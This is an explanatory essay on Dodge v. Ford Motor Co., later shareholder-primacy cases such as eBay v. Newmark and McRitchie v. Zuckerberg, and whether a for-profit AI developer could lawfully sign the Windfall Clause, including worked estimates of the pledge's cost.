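# Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. and the legality of AI companies' benefit-sharing pledges

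## What did the Michigan court decide in Dodge v. Ford?

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. Two minority shareholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, had sued because Henry Ford, who controlled the company, wanted to put nearly all of its profits into expansion and cheaper cars. The court also wrote, in passing, that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Lawyers have quoted that line ever since as the classic statement of shareholder primacy, the view that directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Temple Law School's *The Purpose of a Corporation* treats this view as today's standard answer to what a corporation is for.

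The case matters to artificial intelligence because some AI companies have made promises that resemble Henry Ford's. A benefit-sharing pledge is a company's promise to give part of its profits or stock to the public or to charity. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn and assigned the rest to a nonprofit, and the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, would have AI developers bind themselves in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits. If the court's famous line about shareholder profit is the law everywhere, directors who sign such a pledge may have no right to give that money away. The court's 1919 order, however, was much narrower than that line.

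### The legal terms

A corporation's shareholders (or stockholders) elect its directors, who form a board that runs the company or hires the people who do. A dividend is a payment of profits to the shareholders, at a set amount per share. Only the board can declare one, so a shareholder in a rich company may receive nothing for years.

Because directors manage other people's money, the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors for breaching this duty, but most such suits fail because of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts do not second-guess an informed, disinterested, good-faith decision by directors, even one that turns out badly.

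A court's holding is its ruling on the point it had to decide, along with the reasoning needed to reach it, and lower courts must follow it. A dictum is a remark that the court did not need to make in order to decide the case. Later courts may find a dictum persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The company and the quarrel

Ford Motor Company opened for business in June 1903 with 1,000 subscribed shares. Henry Ford took 255 and the Dodge brothers took 50 each. The Dodges were machinists who at first built almost the whole car, apart from the body and tires, from Ford's drawings. By 1916 Ford held 58% of the stock and the brothers together held 10%.

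By then the brothers were also Ford's competitors. They had brought out their own car in 1914, according to The Henry Ford museum's *1918 Dodge Brothers Touring Car*. Their car was bigger and more expensive than Ford's Model T, though buyers could presumably compare the two.

The company paid a regular dividend of 5% a month on its capital stock of $2 million, which came to 60%, or $1.2 million, a year. The Dodges argued that the company was using far more capital than the nominal $2 million, and that they were earning little more than 1% on this larger sum. Shareholders had received much more from special dividends, which totaled $41 million between December 1911 and October 1915, but the company then stopped paying them.

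They stopped early in what became the best year in the company's history. In the twelve months to July 31, 1916, the company sold 472,350 cars and made a profit of almost $60 million. It held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds, and its surplus (assets minus debts and capital stock) was almost $112 million. Ford announced that the greatest share of the profits would go back into the business. On August 1 he cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company had been selling every car it could make at the old price. The court later estimated that the cut would cost the company at least $48 million for the year, or $80 on each of the 600,000 cars the existing factory could make.

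The rest of the plan was construction. The company was more or less duplicating its Highland Park factory, at an estimated cost of $9,895,000. In November 1916 the board also voted $11,325,000 for blast furnaces and foundries on the River Rouge, near Detroit, where Ford meant to cast parts straight from iron ore, a process nobody had yet used commercially. Ford hoped to reach a million cars a year.

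In September 1916, the Dodges wrote to ask for at least half of the cash surplus. Ford's son Edsel, the company's secretary, answered in October that a larger dividend would be unwise. The Dodges sued on November 2, now seeking three-quarters of the cash, a halt to the expansion, and the payout of practically all future earnings. Six days later the board declared a special dividend of $2 million, which did not satisfy them.

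### What Ford said in court

The trial opened in May 1917. *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Kawaguchi, 2014) reprints long stretches of Ford's cross-examination by the Dodges' lawyer, Elliot Stevenson. When Stevenson asked what the company was organized for, if not for profits, Ford answered, "to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned." Some accounts add "incidentally to make money."

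This exchange is well remembered and did not help Ford, but the transcript as a whole is more mixed. A little earlier, Stevenson had pressed Ford about a newspaper interview in which he had called the company's profits "awful" and not right. Stevenson asked why they were not right if conscience had nothing to do with it, and Ford replied, "It isn't good business." When Stevenson suggested that Ford's main aim was the most good for the most people, Ford added "and the stockholders." In the interview, which Kawaguchi also reprints, Ford had defended low prices as a way to enlarge the market and raise total profit, and had pointed out that he could not cost the Dodges $10 without costing himself $58.

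### What the two courts ordered

On December 5, 1917, the circuit court in Wayne County granted the Dodges nearly everything they had asked for. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed most of that decree on February 7, 1919.

| Matter | Circuit court, 1917 | Supreme Court, 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Special dividend of $19,275,385.96 | Ordered the directors to declare it within 30 days | Affirmed |
| River Rouge smelter | Banned it for good, and told Ford and two fellow directors to repay the money spent on it | Reversed |
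| Further growth in plant and other fixed assets | Froze them at their December 1917 level | Reversed |
| Future cash beyond the needs of the business | Ordered its distribution as dividends | Reversed |

The circuit court based the dividend on the $52,550,771.92 in cash that the company had at the end of July 1916. It took half of that, $26,275,385.96, which was the share the Dodges had asked for in their letter. It then subtracted $7 million for special dividends paid since the suit began, leaving $19,275,385.96.

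Shareholders receive dividends in proportion to their shares, so about $1.9 million of the total went to the Dodges and about $11.2 million to Henry Ford. The company appears to have paid the dividend in July 1919, based on *Kales v. Woodworth* (Simons, 1927), a later tax case about one stockholder's portion. The Michigan Supreme Court also charged the Dodges two-thirds of the costs of the appeal, which roughly reflects how much of their earlier victory they had lost.

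### Where the purpose passage sits

Justice Ostrander wrote the opinion, and four other justices joined it. Justice Moore concurred separately and pointed to the size of the surplus, according to the Casebriefs study guide *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*

Ostrander first rejected three arguments that the expansion was unlawful whatever its motive. Michigan law capped a manufacturing company's capital stock, but he read the cap as limiting what founders could put in at the start, not what the company could later own. He also concluded that a car maker could lawfully smelt iron for its own cars, and that the Dodges had not proved that the plan broke the antitrust laws. The two remaining questions were whether the expansion harmed the shareholders so badly that a court should stop it, and whether the board had acted arbitrarily in withholding the special dividend.

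He applied a rule to both that neither side disputed. Directors decide on dividends, and a court intervenes only if they commit fraud, misuse the company's funds, or refuse to distribute profits that the business could easily spare, where that refusal amounts to a breach of good faith. This was the business judgment rule as it stood at the time.

Ostrander thought that Henry Ford had "to some extent" the attitude of someone who had already given the shareholders large gains and expected them to be content with whatever came next. Ostrander also had no doubt that philanthropic feelings had strongly influenced the company's policy. Ford's lawyers argued that a humanitarian motive does not invalidate an otherwise lawful business decision, and the court did not dispute this in general. In the court's view, a company may build a hospital for its workers, but it may not have a general plan to benefit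 mankind at other people's expense.

The court answered that argument in the purpose passage. It said that a business corporation is organized and carried on "primarily for the profit of ..." and that directors must use their powers to that end. Directors may choose the means but not change the end, so they may not reduce profits, or withhold them from shareholders, in order to devote them to other purposes. In the next paragraph, the court left wages, working hours and prices to the directors' good-faith discretion, but forbade them to run a company mainly for the benefit of others, with shareholders gaining only incidentally.

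The court nevertheless let the price cut and the smelter go ahead. In the next paragraph of the opinion, Ostrander declined to interfere with the expansion at all. He reasoned that the company could raise its prices again whenever it liked, that long-range plans are hard to assess, that its management had an excellent record, and that "the judges are not business experts." Whatever the directors' motives were, he was not convinced that their conduct threatened the shareholders.

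The court addressed the dividend last. Ostrander assumed for the sake of argument that the whole plan served the best interests of the company and its shareholders. The plan would cost about $24.2 million. Even if the company spent all of that at once, it would have nearly $30 million left in cash and bonds. In fact it would spend the money gradually, while cash from sales came in every day. On those figures, the court concluded that the directors had a duty to pay out a very large sum in dividends in August 1916.

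The subtraction does not depend on Ford's wish to do good. But the rule Ostrander applied requires a breach of good faith, and a reader can see that breach in Ford's attitude to shareholders. This is why there has been a long dispute over whether the passage on purpose is holding or dictum. Wilgus, a lawyer of the time, thought in *Corporations, Shareholders' Right to Have a Dividend Declared and Paid* (1919) that the questions were not new and that the decision, with one exception, was not unusual, though the sums were enormous.

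### Why Ford talked about doing good

A court this reluctant to judge business plans would probably have welcomed a plain business defense. In *Dodge v. Ford*, Mark Roe (2021), a corporate law professor at Harvard, tries to explain why Ford talked like a philanthropist instead. The usual explanation is that Ford withheld dividends to make the Dodges sell him their shares cheaply, and perhaps also to deprive a rival car maker of cash. Roe accepts that this may have been part of Ford's motive but doubts that it was the main part, because the savings were small compared with what Ford was spending. The Dodges had offered their stock for $35 million and eventually sold it for $25 million. Even if Ford saved several times that difference on the other minority shareholders, he was spending hundreds of millions on River Rouge and on wages.

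Roe points out that Ford Motor had 96% of the market for popular cars and made about half of all cars built in the United States. Keeping that monopoly took a huge factory and workers willing to stand at an assembly line all day. In January 1914 Ford had doubled pay to $5 a day, which cost about $10 million a year, while a radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World, was trying to organize his plant. On Roe's reading, the company was sharing its monopoly profit with its workers because it could not keep the monopoly without them. Saying so in court would have alienated workers and car buyers, and might have attracted the antitrust authorities, whom Congress had just given new powers. Ford spoke of public service instead, which was also good for business.

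Roe uses the same analysis to criticize the court's subtraction, since a company twice its former size plausibly needs twice the cash. If Ford Motor had kept paying out 66% of its profits, as it did in 1915, its cash would have fallen to about $300,000 in 1917, when it actually held $45 million. Roe concedes that this calculation overstates the danger, because a court would have stopped ordering dividends as the money ran down. Still, he finds the circuit court's decree more coherent than the Supreme Court's, which allowed Ford's expansion but ordered the company to pay out as dividends much of the money he meant to spend on it.

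The market share, the wage and the cash figures are matters of record. Roe infers Ford's reason for testifying as he did, and signals this with words like "plausibly" and "consistent with." The evidence closest to direct is an associate's recollection that Ford said he would beat the union by paying $5 a day, but that remark was about the wage, which Ford announced nearly three years before the lawsuit. Roe also cites historians who believe the union was already in decline by then and the company had largely solved its absenteeism before it raised pay.

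Another difficulty is that Roe writes as though Ford passed up the business defense, when the opinion shows that he pleaded one. In his written answer to the suit, Ford denied that the board had cut the price for any reason except the permanent good of the company. He called the expansion essential to continued success and cited the sales department's estimate that the company could sell 100,000 trucks in a year when it could build only 10,000. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the board had full power over the surplus so long as it acted in good faith. Ford's answer did not give the particular business reason Roe has in mind, a monopoly worth guarding, and the company denied in its own answer any idea of creating one. Roe's theory therefore explains that omission, and Ford's manner on the witness stand, better than it explains a missing business defense, because Ford raised such a defense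 and the court largely accepted it when it let the expansion go ahead.

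## Must directors put shareholders' profit first today?

Most of the recent argument over the purpose passage responds to Lynn Stout, a corporate law professor at UCLA. In her 2008 article *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* and her 2012 book *The Shareholder Value Myth*, she argued that the passage was an offhand remark, that the case was really about a controlling shareholder mistreating a minority, and that modern courts, especially Delaware's, do not follow it. In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), her former colleague Stephen Bainbridge answers her point by point and concludes that the case was good law in 1919 and still is.

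Stout also objected to the goal of maximizing shareholder wealth on economic grounds, calling it inefficient at best and incoherent at worst in *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation*, where she and Macey summed up their 2008 law review debate. Her objection is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't settle what the law currently requires.

### Holding or dictum

Bainbridge argues that the passage was part of the holding. The court could order a dividend only if the board had abused its discretion in refusing one. To find an abuse, he says, the court had to conclude that the directors were running the company mainly for other people, with shareholders gaining only incidentally, so the rule against doing so was necessary to the result. He builds on the work of Jonathan Macey of Yale, Stout's opponent in the 2008 debate. Macey thinks Henry Ford would have won if he had defended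 his plans as a way to make money, so the outcome depended on "what he said he was doing" and not on what he did.

The claim that the judges could not have ordered the dividend without the passage on corporate purpose seems too strong. Justice Ostrander used the company's cash figures to justify the dividend, even while assuming that Ford's whole plan served the shareholders. Henry Ford's testimony may still have helped the judges find the bad faith that their rule required.

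Stout instead read *Dodge* as a case of minority oppression, in which a controlling shareholder uses that control to deprive the other shareholders of their fair return. Gordon Smith, another law professor, had made the same argument in 1998. The facts fit this reading well, since the Dodges could not outvote Ford.

Bainbridge replies by citing the legal scholar Amir Licht's remark that the case would never have become so famous if it were just a quarrel between majority and minority shareholders. The remark explains the case's reputation better than the court's decision. Bainbridge's evidence about how lawyers read the case is stronger. A 1919 annotation in *American Law Reports* treated it as a case about the fundamental purpose of a business corporation. In 1932 Merrick Dodd, who wanted directors to serve the public as well as shareholders, conceded that it stated the orthodox view. Bainbridge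 admits that some writers of the time, including one in the *Yale Law Journal*, saw the dividend ruling as protection for minority shareholders.

For a Michigan director today, the dispute over whether the 1919 purpose passage was dictum matters less than it seems to, because later courts can adopt a dictum as their own rule. In April 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court repeated the gist of the passage in *Murphy v. Inman* and said that the essence of directors' duties is to get each stockholder the best possible return. Bainbridge found that a leading legal database lists only two decisions as negative toward *Dodge*. Both concerned mutual insurance companies, which exist to sell their members affordable insurance.

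About thirty states have "constituency statutes," which allow but do not require directors to consider employees, customers and communities alongside shareholders. Neither Michigan nor Delaware has one. Legislatures passed nearly all of these statutes in response to the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and early 1990s. According to Bainbridge, barely over thirty court decisions cite them.

### A duty that courts rarely enforce

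Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago takes a position between Stout's and Bainbridge's. In an abstract that Legal History Blog reprints, he writes that people often misread *Dodge* as setting a legal rule of shareholder wealth maximization. He considers profit maximization a standard of conduct for directors, "not a legal mandate." A standard of conduct describes how directors should behave, but a decision that falls short of it does not necessarily make them liable. Henderson notes that the business judgment rule protects many such decisions.

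Macey's position is closer to Henderson's than his role in the debate suggests. He defends shareholder wealth maximization as a valid goal for corporate law and an ethical requirement, even where it is practically impossible to enforce.

Bainbridge imagines a cigarette company whose board bans all advertising of its products, knowing that it will sell fewer cigarettes. If a shareholder sued, he says, the business judgment rule would doubtless keep the court from reviewing the decision. Stout treated this kind of deference as proof that directors have no duty to put shareholders' profit first. She argued that courts protect directors whenever anyone can plausibly connect the decision to a possible future benefit for shareholders, however unlikely.

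Jeffrey Lipshaw (2021) goes further and calls judges' remarks about companies existing to enrich their shareholders "meaningless" rather than right or wrong. In his view, the business judgment rule alone determines how directors may divide a company's surplus, because it justifies almost any division they can connect to the interests of the enterprise.

Bainbridge answers that the business judgment rule is a rule of abstention. When a court declines to decide whether directors breached a duty, it has not ruled that they had no duty. He tells his students to think of the rule as the hard shell of a Tootsie Pop lollipop and the duty as its chewy center, which is still there even though the shell keeps people from eating it.

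The logic is sound, though it doesn't show that the duty matters much. Even without lawsuits, the duty can affect directors who want to obey the law and the lawyers who advise them. It matters more in court when the business judgment rule does not prevent review. Bainbridge points to several Delaware cases where this happened, and directors lost some of them, which is hard to reconcile with Lipshaw's word "meaningless."

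### Delaware's answer

Michigan judgments do not bind Delaware courts, and Delaware law matters far more to large companies. About two-thirds of publicly traded US companies and more than 60% of the Fortune 500 are Delaware corporations, according to H2O's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, part of an open-access casebook. Delaware law governs their internal affairs even if their offices and factories are elsewhere.

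Robert Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, thinks Delaware law so clearly requires directors to put stockholders first that a lawyer who advised a client otherwise would be committing malpractice. He relies heavily on two takeover cases. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), which concerned how a board may respond to an unwelcome bid, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the "basic principle" that directors must act in the best interests of the corporation's stockholders. But it also said that the board could weigh the bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. Stout relied on that list.

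The same court soon limited the list in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). It said that a board may consider other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders." Once a board has decided to sell control of the company, it may not consider the other groups and must get the best price.

Miller concludes from this that directors may benefit other people only as a means of benefiting shareholders. For example, a board may give departing employees severance pay that the company does not owe them if it expects this to attract good workers later. Judges defer heavily to directors on whether such a plan will work and how long it may take. They do not defer on whether the plan must aim to benefit shareholders, a requirement Miller calls "absolute and unremitting."

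Stout called *Revlon* a narrow exception for companies that are about to stop being public, and inferred that directors are otherwise free to put other interests first. Bainbridge replies with an argument from David Yosifon, a law professor who would like directors to serve other groups too but thinks current law forbids it. Yosifon points out that a rule requiring the best price in a sale does not imply that directors may ignore profit the rest of the time. He adds that Stout never quoted the court's sentence about benefits to stockholders, which covers companies that are not for sale.

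The wording of the opinions favors Miller and Bainbridge. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, took their side in 2015 and accused scholars who disagreed of pretending about the law. But the Delaware cases that Bainbridge examines most closely all arose from takeovers, sales or financial restructurings. No court in those cases struck down an ordinary business decision because it was too generous to workers or the public.

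### When directors admit it

The closest modern parallel to Henry Ford's case involves craigslist, the classified-ad website. In August 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and dominated the board, and they said openly that they ran the site to help communities, not to make profits for shareholders.

They later took three steps against eBay. They staggered the directors' terms so that eBay could not elect a director on its own, issued new stock, and adopted a rights plan that in effect kept eBay from enlarging its stake or selling all of it to one outside buyer. eBay sued. In September 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears the state's corporate cases, upheld the staggered board but rescinded the rights plan and the stock issue as breaches of fiduciary duty, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay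 Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

Chancellor William Chandler, who wrote the opinion, admired what Newmark and Buckmaster were doing. But they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also said the court would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher pay or a particular culture ultimately helps stockholders.

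Scholars have since argued about *eBay* as they did about *Dodge*. David Wishnick calls Chandler's language dictum because the opinion gives two other grounds for rescinding the rights plan. Lyman Johnson observes that the decision did not change how craigslist ran its business.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), by contrast, an Illinois court sided with the directors. Philip Wrigley, of the chewing-gum company, controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, a Delaware corporation, according to H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. The Cubs played home games only in daylight. In 1966 William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares, sued to make the team install lights, arguing that they would raise revenue. Wrigley cited the disturbance to people living near the ballpark, and the trial court dismissed the suit after three months, according to Illinois Courts.

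The appeals court held that it would not second-guess the board unless there was fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, according to H2O's summary. Bainbridge notes that the judges speculated about the board's possible motives but said that ruling on whether those motives were proper was beyond their "jurisdiction and ability."

| Case | Aim stated by those in control | What the court stopped | What it left alone |
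|---|---|---|---|
| *Dodge v. Ford* (Michigan, 1919) | To do good for everybody concerned | Withholding the special dividend | The price cut and the smelter |
| *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (Illinois, 1968) | To avoid disturbing the neighbors | Nothing | Daytime-only baseball |
| *eBay v. Newmark* (Delaware, 2010) | To serve communities ahead of profit | The rights plan and the stock issue | The staggered board and the way craigslist did business |

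Bainbridge comes close to saying that directors lose when they admit to giving up profit and win when they don't. He reads *Dodge* as giving directors wide discretion as long as they claim to use it for shareholder value. Ford, Newmark and Buckmaster seem to fit this pattern, since all three declined to make that claim and each lost at least part of his case.

They did not lose everything. Both courts left the generous business policy alone and ruled only against a measure aimed at the shareholders, which was a refusal to pay them cash in one case and a limit on what they could do with their stock in the other. In both cases the losing side controlled a company with few shareholders, and the plaintiffs held a large minority stake. Since the losing side had both been candid and held control, we can't tell from these cases which of the two led to the loss. *Revlon* is some evidence that directors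 can lose without any admission of this kind. Revlon was a public company with no controlling shareholder, and its directors lost because they had favored one bidder while selling the company.

Directors who admit to giving up profit for another end probably lose their best defense, but keeping quiet doesn't make their conduct lawful. Miller holds that directors act in good faith only if they sincerely aim to maximize value for shareholders, so a board that sacrifices profit for another end and then invents a business reason has breached its duty, even if no court finds out.

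### Which interests of shareholders count

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, accepted that directors must serve stockholders and tried to use that duty to benefit the public. He argued that prudent investors diversify, so their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. A company that makes money by harming everyone else may therefore make its own diversified shareholders poorer. He concluded that directors must manage the company in the way that is best for the economy as a whole.

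Meta looked like a good test because institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75% of its publicly traded shares, while Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes with only 13.6% of the equity. His stock was worth about $67.6 billion, so he stood to gain if Meta outperformed the market. McRitchie alleged that the company had pursued user engagement in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health and political debate. He also compared the $5 billion the board said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion Meta spent on share buybacks in 2021.

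Meta's directors did not deny that they managed the company for its own value alone, and argued that Delaware law required it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster agreed and dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular corporation, and that those duties do not cover a decision's effects on the stockholders' other investments. He thought this so basic that no Delaware court had needed to say it.

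Laster accepted that a factory can profit by polluting if the harm falls on its neighbors. But he noted that lawmakers can deal with such harms through regulation, taxes and subsidies, and he doubted that a new fiduciary duty would work better. He also said founders who like McRitchie's theory can write it into their company's certificate of incorporation.

A board may choose to do more than the ruling lets shareholders demand. According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), courts will not compel directors to manage for diversified investors, but the business judgment rule still lets a board consider those investors' wishes in its business strategy, so long as shareholders accept it.

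### How stable the rule is

Ann Lipton argues in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (2025) that Delaware's judges have good reason to keep repeating that stockholders come first. After the Second World War, she writes, Americans trusted managers to run large companies for the community as a whole. That trust faded after the business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, and shareholder primacy became a check on managers' power. It gave managers one measurable goal and left workers, customers and neighbors to rely on contracts, markets and regulation. It also let Delaware present its corporate law as apolitical, which was useful for a state with 0.3% of the country's population and enormous influence over the country's companies.

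Lipton thinks this compromise is failing. The public accepts corporate power only if companies appear to serve society, so the social questions that shareholder primacy was supposed to exclude return. She cites the fights over environmental and social investing and over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. Some companies have reincorporated outside Delaware or threatened to, and the state's legislature has responded by removing what she considers critical features of its law.

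Delaware directors still owe a duty to stockholders. Lipton notes that the state's judges have lately stated that duty more forcefully, and she reads their insistence as "something like a cry for help," an appeal for other parts of government to regulate what corporate law cannot. But her article suggests that the rule rests on a political bargain, which makes it less permanent than Miller's long line of precedents implies.

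### Two questions that the dispute merges

Stout and her critics are often answering different questions, one of which is what directors should aim for. Michigan and Delaware courts say directors should aim for long-run shareholder value, which supports Bainbridge and Miller's position better than Stout's. Henderson accepts the same aim as a standard of conduct but won't call it a mandate.

Stout was mostly right about what courts will stop directors from doing. Judges rarely interfere with wages, prices, donations or long-range plans. They are much more likely to step in when directors have a conflict of interest, are selling the company, or openly put another purpose ahead of profit while depriving minority shareholders of something specific. If the cigarette company's board gave up those sales without expecting anything in return for shareholders, it breached its duty but would very probably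 still win in court.

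## Could an ordinary company lawfully sign the Windfall Clause?

A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and courts rarely object to gifts of that size. A company that signed the Windfall Clause could one day owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) argues that an ordinary for-profit corporation could still lawfully sign it, mainly because the company would probably never have to pay. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, and his colleagues wrote the proposal at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI helped fund the work and employed O'Keefe.

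### What a signatory would owe

The Clause is a contract in which an AI developer promises a share of its yearly profits before income tax to a "distributor," a body that would spend the money for the public's benefit. The share depends on how large the profits are relative to gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. It is calculated in brackets, like an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

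The authors offer the rates below only as an illustration. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD expected world output that year to be $268 trillion (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
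| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away 9.8% of its profits, which is more than all Americans gave to charity in 2018. The small payments in the 1% bracket have a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because a company that has paid for some years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

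In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, with about $111 billion in profits, reached the 1% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket, where they consider profits a windfall.

Suppose Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, has a net income of $65 billion a quarter, or about $260 billion a year, and world output is roughly $120 trillion. Nvidia would then also be in the 1% bracket. It would owe about $1.4 billion a year, or somewhat more because the Clause counts profits before tax. It would have to earn about $1.2 trillion a year to reach the 20% bracket.

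### Why directors may give money away

Delaware law gives every corporation the power to donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" (title 8, section 122(9) of the Delaware Code). Directors can still breach their fiduciary duty by using that power badly, so they need a reason to think a gift serves the company.

Under the business judgment rule, that reason can be an intangible or uncertain benefit, such as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues think a signatory could recruit researchers more easily and face less risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. But a pledge that may never pay out would presumably improve a company's reputation less than years of good conduct would.

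Court decisions have set limits on corporate gifts. In *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953), New Jersey's highest court upheld a manufacturer's $1,500 donation to Princeton University, noting that nobody had suggested it went to a "pet charity" of the directors. It was a friendly suit, in which both sides wanted a ruling, so nobody argued hard that the donation was unlawful. In *Theodora v. Henderson* (1969), the Delaware Court of Chancery required corporate gifts to be reasonable and called the federal tax deduction for charity a "helpful guide." A corporation can deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income each year.

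The Delaware Supreme Court applied the same test in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). Occidental Petroleum had agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Shareholders sued and then settled, subject to court approval. Estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income. The trial court approved the settlement and the Supreme Court affirmed, without either court deciding which figure was right. The case shows how far judges will defer to directors, even on a gift close to a pet charity, but it is weak authority for gifts above 10%.

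O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporation's philanthropy. They cite *Dodge v. Ford* only in an endnote, as an example of early hostility to corporate philanthropy.

*Dodge* is weak precedent against signing the Windfall Clause. It is Michigan law, and the court ordered Ford to pay out cash that the company already held and could spare. A company that signs the Clause takes nothing from its shareholders on the day it signs, and it pays a large sum only after becoming extraordinarily profitable. But directors would repeat Henry Ford's mistake if they announced that they had signed purely for humanity's sake and expected nothing for shareholders.

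### Judging the promise on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise *ex ante*, by what the directors knew when they made it, and not *ex post*, by how it turned out. A donation of $488 billion looks hard to defend as reasonable, but on their view the relevant cost is the sum the company might owe, multiplied by the chance of owing it and discounted because payment is far away.

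This follows from the reasons for the business judgment rule. Directors who feared being judged in hindsight would avoid good risks, and shareholders would be poorer. The authors also cite *In re Tyson Foods* (2007), a Delaware case that dealt partly with benefits promised to a consultant's wife. The judge wrote that the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk when the company made the contract, not the amount it paid after the consultant died.

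*The Windfall Clause* compares the pledge mainly with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at $0.06 each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained over $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier in 2005, the whole company was valued at only $100 million. Granting the options was probably reasonable at the time, though it would be absurd to choose a payment that large in hindsight.

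The comparison works for the timing of the valuation but less well for what the company gets in return. Facebook was paying for Zuckerberg's work and gave him a reason to raise the share price, whereas a signatory of the Clause gets goodwill, which is harder to value and may fade long before any payment is due.

The *ex ante* argument is also less necessary than it first appears. Under the illustrative brackets, the total payment stays below 10% of profits until profits reach about 1.9% of gross world product, so even the $488 billion payment roughly fits the tax guide. For a company whose profits equal 10% of gross world product, the payment is about 18% of profits, and the legal case for payments that large depends more on the *ex ante* argument.

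### What the promise costs

To estimate the cost at signing, O'Keefe and colleagues gave a company in 2019 a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward, forever, and a 99% chance of owing nothing. They chose a discount rate of 10%, about what internet software companies pay for capital. They then multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay:

0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = $649 million

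They describe this as only 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in that year.

Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year. Multiplying by 0.9 instead discounts at about 11.1%, and the small difference compounds over four decades. The standard method gives about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations. This correction barely weakens the legal argument, because a large company could still afford the sum.

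The date and the odds matter far more. The 2060 date is based on a survey in which AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task by around 2061. Anyone who expects such systems sooner will get very different results.

| Payments begin | Chance of a windfall | Multiplying by 0.9 | Dividing by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 41 years | 1% | $649 million | $1.08 billion |
| In 41 years | 10% | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
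| In 6 years | 1% | $25.9 billion | $30.3 billion |
| In 6 years | 10% | $259 billion | $303 billion |

Bringing the payments forward by 35 years raises the cost about fortyfold by the paper's method, and raising the odds from 1% to 10% multiplies it by another ten. The table may understate the cost of an early windfall, since it keeps the yearly payment at $488 billion. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company with $5 trillion in profits would owe about $770 billion.

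### Would a pledge signed now still pass?

The proposal always depended on early signatures. In *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier and shorter paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) wrote that they wanted the Clause in effect before any AI firm had "a serious prospect" of windfall profits. The 2020 version concedes that signing could itself breach the directors' duty if those profits were "imminent." The leading AI developers are now somewhere in the wide range between a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060 and an imminent one.

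Whether $259 billion is too much depends on what a judge compares it with. By the same method, the company's 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year in profits, starting in six years, is worth about $2.7 trillion today. The company would be pledging a little under a tenth of that value, and the fraction stays the same if the start date or the probability changes.

The pledge is much harder to justify when compared with current income. If a court treated the whole expected cost as a gift made on the day of signing, a $259 billion pledge would fit the 10% guide only for a company with $2.6 trillion in taxable income. Even the original $649 million would require about $6.5 billion, and a loss-making AI start-up has no taxable income. None of the gift cases that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on involved a promise like this, so it is unclear which comparison a court would use.

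Shareholders' actual losses might also be smaller than these figures. A company earning several percent of world output would face intense pressure for new taxes or even nationalization, so it might not keep all of the money even without a pledge. A pledge that reduced this pressure would benefit shareholders.

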